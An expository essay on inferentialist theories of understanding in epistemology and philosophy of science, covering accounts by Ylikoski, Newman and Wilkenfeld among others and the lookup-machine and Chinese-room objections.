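# Understanding as inferential ability, and why the ability alone is not enough

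## What it means to say that someone understands something

People say that a mechanic understands engines, that a historian understands the U.S. Civil War, or that a householder understands why the pipe burst. Philosophers of knowledge and science have asked what a person must have, or be able to do, for such a statement to be true. On one family of accounts, called inferentialist, understanding something consists in being able to draw inferences about it.

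A simple case motivates these accounts. Suppose a man has read an authoritative textbook on computers and remembers it well. He knows that the hard disk stores programs, that most computers need stored programs to function, and that overheating can break components. Then his own computer stops working, and he cannot use any of this knowledge. It does not occur to him that a broken hard disk may be the cause, or that he should look for sources of overheating before it happens again. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) describe such a person in *Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on what it takes to explain medical AI systems, and remark that we would be reluctant to say he understands computers.

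An inference is a step from things one already accepts to something further that they support. The man in the example fails to make two kinds. A theoretical inference, which concerns what is the case, would lead to the conclusion "The computer stopped working because the hard disk broke." A practical inference, which concerns what to do, would lead to "We should look for sources of overheating." People often make both together. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, the philosopher of language Brandom (2018) gives the example of someone who takes the thing in her hand to be a raspberry, and red, and so can conclude that it is ripe and then eat it.

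### Why knowing the facts seems to fall short

The textbook's reader knows everything in it, and all of it is true, so it is not obvious why he still lacks understanding. Part of the answer is a contrast between knowledge and understanding that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws from ancient philosophy. Knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces. Anyone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and the things people understand tend to have connected parts. People understand even a minor event like a spilled cup of coffee by connecting it with another, such as a knee jostling the table. Plato and Aristotle seem to have meant this kind of connected state by *episteme*, which translators have usually rendered as "knowledge", though several scholars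 now prefer "understanding".

A student who only memorises facts from a textbook may know a lot but seem to understand very little. It is considerably harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding in Epistemology*.

Suppose a reliable friend gives the man with the dead computer the one fact he might seem to lack, that it stopped because the hard disk broke. He now knows why it stopped, but philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge is enough for understanding. Bradford Skow, one of the philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, thinks a person can know that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid and still not understand why, because he has no idea how acid does this. Stephen Grimm objects that this demand would rule out most everyday understanding.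 A cook who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions understands why they are watering, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism. The two cases have the same structure, but intuitions about them conflict, so neither is strong evidence alone. Paulina Sliwa's view that there is some understanding in such cases, though perhaps not a lot, fits both.

Some philosophers doubt that ability is what separates understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge takes abilities too. To know that the traffic light is red, for example, I must be able to get the colour right when it changes. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something is so means knowing a correct explanation of it, and that the abilities involved are not special. Kelp (2015) objects to Khalifa's view in *Understanding Phenomena*, worrying that a student could memorise a correct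 explanation of why gravitational acceleration does not depend on mass, for instance, without understanding why this is so.

Sullivan's point is fair, but it does not refute the textbook case. The man lacks the ability to work out what several facts imply together, which takes more than the ability to keep track of a single fact. An inferentialist needs to show only that understanding requires this ability, not that the ability is unusual or that nobody uses it in acquiring ordinary knowledge.

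### Understanding why, understanding a thing, understanding a sentence

The verb "understand" takes many kinds of object. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson begins with a scientist who understands the why and how of things, a musician who understands her instrument and an athlete who understands her sport, and asks how these forms of understanding are related. Epistemologists mostly sort them by grammar, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual categories. "She understands why the house burned down" ascribes understanding why. "She understands the presidency" ascribes objectual understanding, the understanding of a thing or a subject matter. Grimm suggests that the object in such cases is something like a system of interdependent parts. "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at two o'clock" often means little more than that John knows it.

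Understanding a sentence is a different kind of understanding, a competence with words and their meanings that belongs to the philosophy of language. A person can understand the sentence "the hard disk has failed" without understanding anything more about hard disks. Philosophers in a long tradition that includes Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood have also held that understanding other people requires reconstructing their point of view from within, which raises separate questions.

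The debate over inferential ability concerns both understanding why something is so and understanding a thing or subject matter. The textbook case involves both. The man does not understand why this computer stopped, and his helplessness is evidence that he does not understand computers. The evidence is not conclusive, since a good technician may be stumped by one machine and still understand computers. But someone who could never say why any computer had stopped would have a poor claim to understand them. It is therefore natural to look for a single account of both kinds of understanding, as Bachmann does in *The Epistemology of Understanding*.

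### Attributions, degrees and the state itself

An understanding attribution is a statement that someone understands something, such as "Jill understands this computer." Kelp calls an attribution like this one, which does not involve degrees, outright. "Jill understands this computer better than Mo does" is a graded attribution. In *Understanding Attribution*, Morales Carbonell sets out two corresponding problems for any theory, which are explaining when an outright attribution is true and explaining how people compare in their understanding.

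Whether someone understands a subject and who understands it better are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. One of two chess beginners may understand the game better even though neither understands it yet. Knowing that two grandmasters both understand chess is also not enough to determine which of them understands it better. A theory that counts a person as understanding something if they have any understanding of it above zero has trouble with the beginners. It implies that people who don't understand chess have no understanding of it at all, so it cannot rank them.

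Someone can understand more of something without understanding it better. Morales Carbonell illustrates this with a toy model in which understanding is a kind of grasp, with a scope *S* (how much the person grasps) and an intensity *I* (how firmly), both measured on the same scale. One person understands more than another if her *S* is greater. She understands better if her weighted sum *rS* + (1 − *r*)*I* is greater, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much scope matters. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann has a scope of 0.8 and an intensity of 0.3, while Ben has 0.5 and 0.7. Ann understands more. If scope and intensity count equally, Ben understands better, by 0.60 to 0.55. If *r* rises to 0.8, Ann understands better, by 0.70 to 0.54. The question of how well someone understands something may therefore have no single answer until we specify what counts as understanding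 it better.

Besides asking what makes an attribution of understanding true, we can ask what people use it for. When somebody with a dead computer says that Jill understands these machines, part of the point is to send people to Jill. Morales Carbonell finds this idea in several earlier writers. Jay Rosenberg held in 1981 that the main function of such attributions is to signal that a person stands in a good epistemic position, and Michael Hannon has argued more recently that we attribute understanding why to good explainers. If that is right, people attribute understanding to mark out whom to defer to. They might then attribute it only in some of the cases that a theory would count as understanding, such as the conspicuously successful ones, so we cannot simply infer what understanding is from how people talk about it.

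The example of the man and his textbook shows only that we would be reluctant to *say* that he understands computers. That reluctance supports a claim about when such statements are true, provided it does not have another source, such as the fact that he would be no use as an adviser. It supports a claim about the state in his head only indirectly. Much of the argument over inferentialist accounts relies on such judgments about what we would say.

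Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it, and from saying that someone understands it. Henk de Regt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with reviving the study of understanding in the philosophy of science, argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gains lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. In ordinary speech, students take back their own claims to understanding when they say they thought they understood a subject until they saw their grade.

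### Two views with the name "inferentialism"

Philosophers also use "inferentialism" for a view about meaning, semantic inferentialism, which holds that the inferences involving a word or sentence determine its meaning. Brandom, its best-known living defender, takes the central idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe objects only because they locate those objects in "a space of implications".

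Brandom uses an invented word to argue that understanding requires inferential ability. In his example, you are given a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". It lights up for doorknobs and cats, but not for windowshades or dogs. You can now apply the word without error, but you still don't know what you are saying when you call something grivey, because nothing follows from it. Similarly, if you find boxes in an attic with red, yellow and green stickers, you learn little from the colors until you find out that the owner put red on boxes to throw away, green on those to keep and yellow on those that need further sorting. You then know what a red sticker means because you know what follows from it.

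On an inferentialist account, understanding something consists in being able to draw inferences about it. A technician's understanding of a computer, for example, consists in her ability to work out from its symptoms which component has failed, and what the machine would do if she replaced it. This account is about understanding the computer itself, and it leaves open how the word "computer" gets its meaning.

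In *Understanding, Normativity, and Scientific Practice*, Lewendon-Evans (2018) aims to use Brandom's theory to explain what the inferential ability in accounts of understanding amounts to. The most useful part of the theory for this purpose is its standard of correctness, which concerns the inferences a speaker ought to draw, not the ones she is disposed to draw. An account of understanding needs a similar distinction, because someone who concludes from every computer breakdown that the hard disk has failed draws inferences fluently but understands very little. This is presumably why Nyrup and Robinson require that a person draw inferences *competently*.

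One can evidently hold that understanding is inferential ability without holding that meaning comes from inference. Grimm, as Lewendon-Evans notes, takes his version from James Woodward's theory of scientific explanation, while Daniel Wilkenfeld and Mark Newman take theirs from cognitive science. Wilkenfeld and Newman explain the ability in terms of mental representations or models that a person manipulates. Lewendon-Evans rejects that part of their accounts because he does not want representation to be the basic notion.

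If Brandom's semantic inferentialism is right, a reader who could draw no inferences from "the hard disk stores programs" would be like a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things. He would not understand the sentence, and it would be odd to credit him with knowing the fact. So the man with the textbook must be able to infer something, perhaps that a computer without a hard disk has lost a place to keep its programs. But he cannot apply that inference to the computer on his desk.

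The idea that understanding is an ability to draw inferences does not settle what those inferences must be based on or which ones count. A person might produce the right answers by luck, by rote or from a story he made up, and it is doubtful that he would understand anything as a result. Perhaps he also needs true beliefs, or knowledge. It is also unclear which inferences he must be able to draw. Nobody can draw every inference about a computer, and writing letters on it requires different inferences from repairing it.

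## The view that understanding is an ability to draw inferences

Inferentialists disagree about whether understanding requires anything besides the ability to draw inferences. Some hold that understanding is just this ability, whatever produces it. Others hold that a person must also have something to reason with, such as a theory or a mental model, and that understanding is the ability to use it.

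### Understanding as performance

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, defends the simplest version of this view. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that understanding is an ability, not a sensation, an experience or a state of mind. In his view, people have this ability because they know how some things depend on others. For example, a person who knows how a lamp's brightness depends on its dimmer can answer what-if questions about the lamp, which ask what would have happened if some condition had been different, or what will happen if someone changes it.

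People can show that they understand something by acting on it, predicting it or explaining it, and Ylikoski attaches a rough measure to each. Acting on a thing includes controlling it, repairing it or building another one, and a mechanic understands an engine better the more kinds of failure she can repair. An astronomer cannot act on a comet, but he can predict where it will go, and he understands it better the more circumstances his predictions cover and the more precise they are. Explaining means answering questions about why things are as they are, and a person's understanding is deeper the more such questions she can answer and the more varied they are. Some mechanics can repair engines but cannot put what they know into words. Ylikoski counts this as understanding too, although he thinks that science requires explicit understanding.

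These measures hold only when other things are equal, and people can predict something without understanding it. In a well-known example from the philosophy of science, one can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't help anyone understand why the pole is that tall. What-if questions show the difference, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow would not make the pole taller.

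According to Ylikoski, we assess whether somebody understands by checking whether she performs according to standards we have set, not by guessing at the representations in her head. The source of the ability may differ from person to person, so long as each performs correctly. A mechanic may well get things right because she has a mental model of an engine, but we judge the model by what she can do, not the other way round. Ylikoski therefore calls understanding a behavioural concept.

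This is a fair description of how teachers and examiners proceed, but it may not settle what understanding is. We find out about most abilities by watching people perform, but that doesn't mean the performance is all there is to them. Ylikoski himself says that understanding consists of knowledge about dependence. Someone who copied answers from someone else could perform correctly for a while without that knowledge.

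One reason to judge understanding by performance is that people overestimate how well they understand things. Ylikoski describes experiments in which Keil and his colleagues taught people to use a seven-point scale and asked them to rate how well they knew how various devices work. The participants rated their initial knowledge again after explaining the devices in detail, after answering questions that experts consider central, and after seeing an expert's explanation. The ratings fell sharply, and the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. Keil suggests several causes, including that people may confuse what they can see by looking at a device with what they have in their heads, and that they explain things so rarely that they have little record of their failures.

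In 2009, Brandom gave related advice to students who wait for an inner light to come on before they believe that they understand. He said they should look instead for practical mastery, the ability to tell when a concept applies and what follows if it does.

According to Ylikoski, understanding comes in degrees and concerns particular aspects of a thing. It can seem like something one either has or lacks because the feeling of understanding often comes all at once. One person may understand a computer's software and another its hardware, while most people just use the programs. They all understand something about the computer, but to say how much, we have to specify which aspects we mean.

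### A model and its user

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, extend this account to people who reason with models. They define understanding a phenomenon as the ability to make correct what-if inferences about it. How much a person understands depends on the number and precision of these inferences, though some are more valuable than others for theory or practice. People's conclusions have to be right, but the model they use to reach them may contain false assumptions.

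On this view, an explanation answers a contrastive question, one about why things are one way rather than another. Explaining why a city is ethnically segregated, for example, requires finding what makes it segregated rather than mixed. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski illustrate this with a model by Thomas Schelling, which represents the city as a checkerboard. Pieces of two kinds, A and B, stand for households, and some squares are empty. A household that dislikes the mix of its neighbours moves to a randomly chosen empty square, and the moves continue until every household is satisfied.

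If households want to be in the majority, the board will obviously end up segregated. It is less obvious whether this can happen when nobody wants it. Suppose that households mind only if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. An A household with three A's among its eight neighbours (37.5%) is satisfied. If one of those three moves out, two of the remaining seven neighbours are A's (about 29%), and the household wants to leave as well. If it does, it lowers the share of A's for any A neighbours it leaves behind and the share of B's for any new B neighbours.

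A few moves can therefore set off many others. One can't work out in one's head whether they will, or where the process will stop, because each household's choice depends on the choices of the rest. Sociologists and economists working with the model found that, even with preferences this mild, households stop moving only when the whole board is highly segregated.

A person with the model can answer what-if questions that she could not answer before. If neighbourhoods were larger, or more homes were vacant, the board would usually still end up segregated. But some changes to the structure of neighbourhoods, the form of the preferences or the probability of random errors would lead to a mixed board. Knowing these exceptions also adds to her understanding, since it lets her answer more questions.

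Someone who gets her answers this way has handed part of the reasoning to a board, a set of equations or a computer program. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the understanding belongs to the modeller and the model together, as a single extended system. They think that how much of the work happens in anyone's brain matters little to the progress of science. We can find out what a model adds by comparing the correct what-if inferences scientists can make with and without it.

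This conclusion is plausible for science, which is a collective enterprise, but less so for individuals. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands segregation will probably not be satisfied by what the pupil can do with a laptop. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski partly answer this by distinguishing between understanding a model and understanding something with it. To understand the checkerboard model, a person must know how its results change with its assumptions, how to adapt it to new situations and which parts matter most when she applies it to a real city. To understand Detroit, she must also know about differences in income and estate agents who steer buyers by race, which the model leaves out. People who use ready-made simulation software can get results without knowing what it assumes, and may mistake their skill with the software for an understanding of cities.

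Kuorikoski and Ylikoski divide explanatory power into five dimensions. Non-sensitivity is how far the explanation still holds when background conditions change. Precision is how well it accounts for fine differences in the outcome. The others are factual accuracy, integration with other knowledge, and cognitive salience, which is how easily people can reason with the explanation. There are trade-offs between these dimensions. The checkerboard model does well on non-sensitivity, since segregation results under many conditions, but it is imprecise about what the segregation will look like. A highly realistic model of Detroit might describe the city better but be too complex to reason with, leaving its users less able to answer what-if questions.

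### Seeing what follows from a theory

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks require the reasoning to use a scientific theory. As Kelp states their condition, a phenomenon is understood scientifically if and only if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a collection of fast molecules can see without an equation that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put numbers into a formula may get the same result, but has not shown that the theory is intelligible to her.

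The ability is a skill in using a theory, which requires more than knowing the theory. De Regt says, for instance, that knowing Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, is not enough to explain why an aeroplane stays up. One also has to be able to construct the explanation from the principle. The condition as stated is a threshold, so we cannot use it to rank two physicists who both meet it.

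An example from Peter Lipton, which Kelp takes up, suggests that requiring a theory is too demanding. Galileo imagined a heavy weight and a light one tied together. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight would hold the heavy one back, and the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy weight alone, so it would also have to fall faster. Someone who follows this argument seems to understand why the acceleration of falling bodies does not depend on their mass, but she has no theory of how the two are related.

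De Regt and Dieks could reply that they mean scientific understanding, which is more demanding. Kelp thinks this would not help them much, because the example comes from the history of science.

### Newman's inferential model

Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, objects to the skill that de Regt requires. He places understanding between memorising an explanation and being able to solve problems with it. For example, the explanation of how an aeroplane stays up is that its wings turn the flow of air, and the air pushes back on the plane at every point of its surface. The plane stays up if the pressure, added up over the whole surface, gives an upward force greater than the plane's weight. Newman argues that a person can follow this explanation and still be unable to do the calculation for any actual plane.

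De Regt asks only for qualitative consequences, not calculations. Newman replies that someone who sees only those has a popular grasp of flight, not a scientific one. This reply does not really save the objection, because Newman needs an example of someone who follows the full explanation but sees none of its qualitative consequences, not even that a plane will lose lift if it loses half its wing area. One would doubt that a person who could not see that had followed the explanation.

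The positive part of Newman's account draws on the psychology of reading. When a reader learns that a driver threw a cigarette from his car, and then that a fire destroyed a forest, she infers that the cigarette started the fire, usually without noticing the inference. In doing so she builds what psychologists call a situation model, a mental representation of the events and what caused them. Newman cites a 2001 study by Cain and colleagues of children with poor reading comprehension. These children were worse at inferences that combine a text with background knowledge, and poorer memory did not explain the difference. Much like the man with the computer textbook, they had trouble selecting the relevant information even when they may have had it in memory.

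To understand a scientific explanation, a person must make several kinds of inference. She makes referential inferences to work out what the terms stand for, and causal and logical inferences to connect the steps. She also has to fit the explanation into the rest of her beliefs without serious conflict. Her inferences must be correct and reach a certain depth. If one thing causes another, she has to infer which properties of the cause enable it to produce the effect.

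Newman (2013), in *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, applies this to the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. He sets out the explanation in 25 steps, which can be shortened as follows.

1. Picture a box of length *L*, with an end wall of area *A*, that contains *N* molecules of mass *m*. A molecule that hits the wall at speed *v*ₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2*mv*ₓ.
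2. It travels to the far end and back before it hits the wall again, which takes a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Its momentum therefore changes at an average rate of *mv*ₓ²/*L*.
3. By Newton's second law, a rate of change of momentum is a force. So *mv*ₓ²/*L* is the average force of this molecule on the wall.
4. The molecules move equally in all directions, so on average *v*ₓ² is a third of *v*², the square of the full speed. The total force is *Nmv*²/3*L*. Pressure is force divided by area, and *LA* is the volume *V*, which gives a pressure of *P* = *Nmv*²/3*V*.
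5. The average kinetic energy of a molecule is *E* = ½*mv*², so *PV* = ⅔*NE*.
6. The ideal gas law says that *PV* = *NkT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. It follows that ⅔*E* = *kT*, so the temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules.

A student could memorise these lines in order and know what each means. Newman would say that she knows the explanation but understands it only once she has connected the lines, for example by inferring from Newton's second law that the quantity in the second line is a force, and that the gas exerts pressure because its molecules strike the wall.

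Newman also sketches a possible mechanism for this, in which beliefs are if-then rules. Someone knows an explanation when the relevant rules are active in her mind, and understands it when further rules of inference link the "then" of one to the "if" of the next. He argues only that the difference between knowing and understanding would take this form if minds worked this way, not that they do.

How deeply somebody understands depends on how many inferences she makes about the causes and how important they are. Most people who can explain a rainbow know that water bends light of different colours by different amounts, but not why, so Newman thinks they have only a low level of understanding. He is close here to Skow, who asked for the mechanism by which acid turns litmus paper red. Grimm objects that such a demand would rule out most everyday understanding, but this has less force against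 Newman, who limits his account to scientific explanations and allows for degrees of understanding.

Newman also differs from other inferentialists in requiring that the person has actually made the inferences. On his view, a student who could connect the lines but has not yet done so has only potential understanding. Ylikoski would presumably say that she already understands, if she would answer correctly when asked. So although Newman calls his model inferential, it describes an achievement more than an ability.

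### Wilkenfeld's definition

A person who thinks about Galileo's two weights has a representation in mind that she can alter, even though the weights are not a theory. She can picture them as two things or as one, and infer a contradiction from the difference. In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) holds that understanding requires only this kind of representation. He starts from the observations that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it, and that understanding is mental, so the manipulations it requires need only be mental. He means his definition to cover events, people and works of art as well as the subject matter of the sciences.

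Kelp quotes the definition in full. Applied to the statement "Jill understands this computer", it has five parts.

- Someone attributes understanding to Jill in a context *C*, and the definition says when that statement is true. This is the first mention of context.
- Jill possesses a mental representation *R* of the computer. Wilkenfeld uses the word for any structure in the mind that has content and that thinking can transform. A theory is one example, but a mental picture will also do.
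- Jill could modify *R* in small ways to produce a second representation, *R′*. She does not have to be doing it now. Which hypothetical situations we consider, in asking whether she could, depends on what is salient in *C*, and this is the second mention of context.
- *R′* must also be a representation of the computer.
- Having *R′* enables Jill to make effective inferences about the computer, or to manipulate it effectively. Here context comes in for the third time, because *C* supplies the standards for what counts as effective.

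Suppose Jill's computer keeps shutting down. In her mental model of it, the fan is turning. She changes the model so that the fan has stopped, infers that the processor would overheat and the machine would switch itself off, and opens the case to look at the fan. Wilkenfeld looks for roughly this ability when he applies the definition to particular cases. The person must at least be able to correct small errors in her representation or use it in new cases.

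Wilkenfeld requires Jill to have a representation in her mind, so he rejects the view that correct performance is enough. He also disagrees with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who think it does not matter whether a model is in someone's head or on a computer. But he does not require that *R* be true or that Jill know it to be true, and Kelp objects that this makes the definition too liberal.

The definition gives the conditions under which someone understands something, but no way to compare Jill's understanding with Mo's. Six years later, in *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more of the useful kind of information about it from an accurate and shorter representation. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

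The idea comes from data compression. Somebody who remembers that a sequence starts with 0 and alternates between 0 and 1 can write out a thousand digits without having memorised them. Wilkenfeld measures the length of a representation by adding the length of the general hypothesis to the length of the description still needed given that hypothesis. A proof in logic can be compressed in a similar way. Students who have just crammed for an exam may recite a derivation of 20 or 30 lines that their teacher does not remember. But the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules, whereas a student who forgets one line may be lost.

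By this measure, two people can answer the same number of what-if questions correctly and still differ in understanding. If Jill and Mo can answer the same questions about computers, but Mo has to remember far more to do so, Jill understands computers better.

### What the accounts imply about one student

Suppose a student, Lena, has worked through the kinetic theory's explanation of temperature. She knows what each line means and has inferred why it follows from the ones before. Using a gas simulation on her laptop, she can also say correctly what would happen to the pressure if the gas were hotter or its container smaller, but she can't do this without the laptop. When her teacher asks why a spray can may burst in a fire, she repeats the derivation and does not see what it has to do with the can.

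For Ylikoski, Lena has some understanding, because she can explain what temperature is, but it is shallow, because she can answer so few questions by herself. If we assess Lena together with her laptop, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would allow, the pair understands much more. How far Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would extend this to real spray cans depends on what Lena knows about the simulation, such as whether it leaves out forces between the molecules. She fails de Regt and Dieks's test because she cannot see without calculating that a hotter gas will press harder on the can. Newman would say that she understands the explanation but lacks the ability to solve problems with it, which he regards as distinct from understanding it.

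On Wilkenfeld's definition, whether Lena understands the behaviour of gases depends on who is talking about her. She has a mental representation of a gas in a box, and perhaps with a small hint she could change it to represent a can at a higher temperature. The statement that she understands the behaviour of gases may be true when two teachers are discussing whether she has kept up with the course, but may be false among engineers who need someone to check a pressure vessel. A classmate might remember only that pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and be able to rebuild the derivation from that. On Wilkenfeld's later account, this classmate understands gases better than Lena if she has to remember every line.

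Newman's verdict is the most generous of these, and it is hard to reconcile with the case of the man and his textbook. The man may also have followed every paragraph as he read it, yet it seemed wrong to say that he understood computers. Newman could answer that Lena understands the explanation of temperature without understanding gases, just as the man may have understood each explanation in his book. If so, the inferences that suffice for understanding an explanation do not suffice for understanding its subject.

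## Right answers without understanding

Some people can answer questions about a subject correctly without seeming to understand it. Whether they are counterexamples to inferentialism depends on how they get the answers and what they would have said if circumstances had been different.

### Copying, luck and politics

Suppose one student gets full marks in a test on gases by copying her neighbour's answers, and another does so by lucky guessing. Neither seems to understand gases. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, uses such students to object to Ylikoski, who judges understanding by correct performance regardless of how a person produces it.

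The easiest reply is that these students lack the ability. Someone who hits a bullseye once by accident is not able to hit bullseyes. The copier would have failed if her neighbour had been absent, and the guesser would almost certainly fail a second test. An inferentialist can therefore say that a person understands only if she would also draw the right inferences in a range of other situations, including ones that never arise.

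Søndergaard includes this requirement in his own account, on which understanding something means being able to use a representation of it. He measures how usable a representation is by its manageability, reliability and scope. Manageability is ease of use. A very accurate representation may be so complex that a person makes mistakes with it or cannot use it at all. Reliability is the probability that the person will succeed at a given type of task, and scope is the number of types of task she can do with it. For example, one student can use a logical theory only to pick out tautologies, statements that are true whatever the facts. Another can also use it to find contradictions and tell valid arguments from invalid ones, so her scope is wider.

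De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, proposed similar measures and warned against equating reliability with a good track record. Suppose a theory would fail in 99 percent of its likely applications, but scientists happen to apply it only in the remaining 1 percent. The theory is still unreliable, and the scientists have been lucky. Similarly, someone who checks a clock that stopped at two will get the time right if she looks at two o'clock, but she has no reliable way of telling the time.

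Søndergaard's example of a lucky scientist, Cindy, is harder, because her success never runs out. Cindy believes in fairies and tries to base her research on this theory. Each time, she mixes up words, picks up a telescope when she wants a microscope, miscalculates badly, and ends up making an extraordinary discovery. Her reliability is low despite her perfect record, since slightly different mistakes would have led nowhere. If we change the story so that she would have succeeded whatever mistakes she made, something other than her theory must be producing the discoveries, and she still does not seem to understand them. Success in other situations is apparently not enough for understanding if it comes from the wrong source.

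Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity brought its supporters success of another kind. They flourished in the mid-twentieth-century Soviet Union, while the authorities imprisoned Darwinian geneticists and killed some of them. De Regt and Gijsbers think it would be perverse to conclude that Lysenko's theory led to more understanding than Darwin's, so they count only success in achieving scientific goals. Søndergaard objects that people also understand things for other purposes, such as a metro system they use only to visit their mothers, and that Cindy achieves scientific goals without understanding. He thinks the trouble with both Lysenko's supporters and Cindy is that the content of the theory does not bring about the success. If Lysenko's ideas had increased crop yields, as he claimed they would, we would be much readier to credit people who used them with understanding.

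Lysenko's supporters had successful careers, but an inferentialist can reply that a successful career is not a correct inference. The supporters drew false conclusions about crops, so they are a problem only for accounts that measure understanding by success at any aim. An inferentialist could also point out that they would have done badly under a different government, but this reply is weaker, because they would not have understood heredity even under a government that nobody could have removed.

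### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that gives sensible answers in every situation but has, he says, "the intelligence of a toaster". He uses it to argue against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason.

To build the machine, a large team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which everything one side says is sensible. The list is extremely long but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. To keep the machine's answers consistent, the programmers might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

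1. A person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is over.

If the programmers know some physics, a person can ask the machine what would happen to a spray can in a fire, or to the pressure in a box if the box shrank, and get the right answer every time. Still, it would be strange to say that the machine understands gases, because it only compares strings of letters with a list, and the programmers did the thinking when they wrote that list.

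Requiring success in other situations does not exclude the machine, because it would have found any other question the person asked on its list too. Block includes this point in the thesis he opens with, that two systems can be alike in everything they do and would do while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. By Søndergaard's measures, the machine is perfectly reliable, its scope is as wide as an hour's conversation allows, and the list is manageable for it if it searches fast enough. Søndergaard also requires a representation that the person manipulates, and he could deny that the machine has one. But he defends this requirement partly by arguing that a student who depends on her neighbour is unreliable, an objection that does not apply to the machine.

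The machine depends on its programmers less directly than the copier depends on her neighbour, though one might object that the two cases are alike. Block answers a similar objection by comparing the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to the machine, since the programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the capacity to answer belongs to the machine. It got that capacity from other people, as a student can learn physics from a good teacher.

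Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but he resembles the copier because he would be helpless without the grandmasters. By contrast, a man with a photographic memory who memorized Block's list in a language he did not understand could carry on a brilliant conversation by himself.

A different objection is that the machine could never exist. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, and the machine is logically possible. This is a fair reply to inferentialists, who say that understanding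 *consists in* an ability to draw inferences.

Smaller tables can exist. Suppose a computer has 20 parts, each of which either works or is broken. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or a little over a million, and a table with a line for each could record what the computer would do. A clerk with this table could answer every what-if question about broken parts without understanding computers. An inferentialist can reply that the clerk's ability is too narrow, because he could not answer a question about a computer with a different design. This is a good reply, and it suggests that in real life nobody gets broad and reliable inferential ability from a table alone. That would make the ability excellent evidence of understanding, which is a weaker claim than that the ability *is* understanding.

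Block anticipates that someone might try to save the definition by requiring the system to avoid an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs. He thinks this requirement concedes his point, because it restricts how the system produces its answers. The requirement may also be too weak or too strong. Some version of the machine may meet it if the system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, but human beings may fail it if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

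Block says only that the machine's processing is not rich enough, without specifying exactly what it lacks. He does not require an intelligent being to process information as people do. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. An inferentialist could therefore accept his argument and concede only that at least one way of producing right answers does not amount to understanding.

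### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks for a larger concession. He starts with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say he didn't, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program can give the same answer using stored information about restaurants.

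Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He uses a set of rules in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the batches are information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of the story.

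Like Block's machine, the room would pass a test of success in other situations, because its rules also apply to stories and questions that the people outside could have chosen instead. But Searle follows rules rather than looking up stored answers. He says that his argument applies to any formal program, because a person could follow it without understanding anything. Requiring that the answers come from compact rules instead of an enormous list therefore doesn't ensure understanding.

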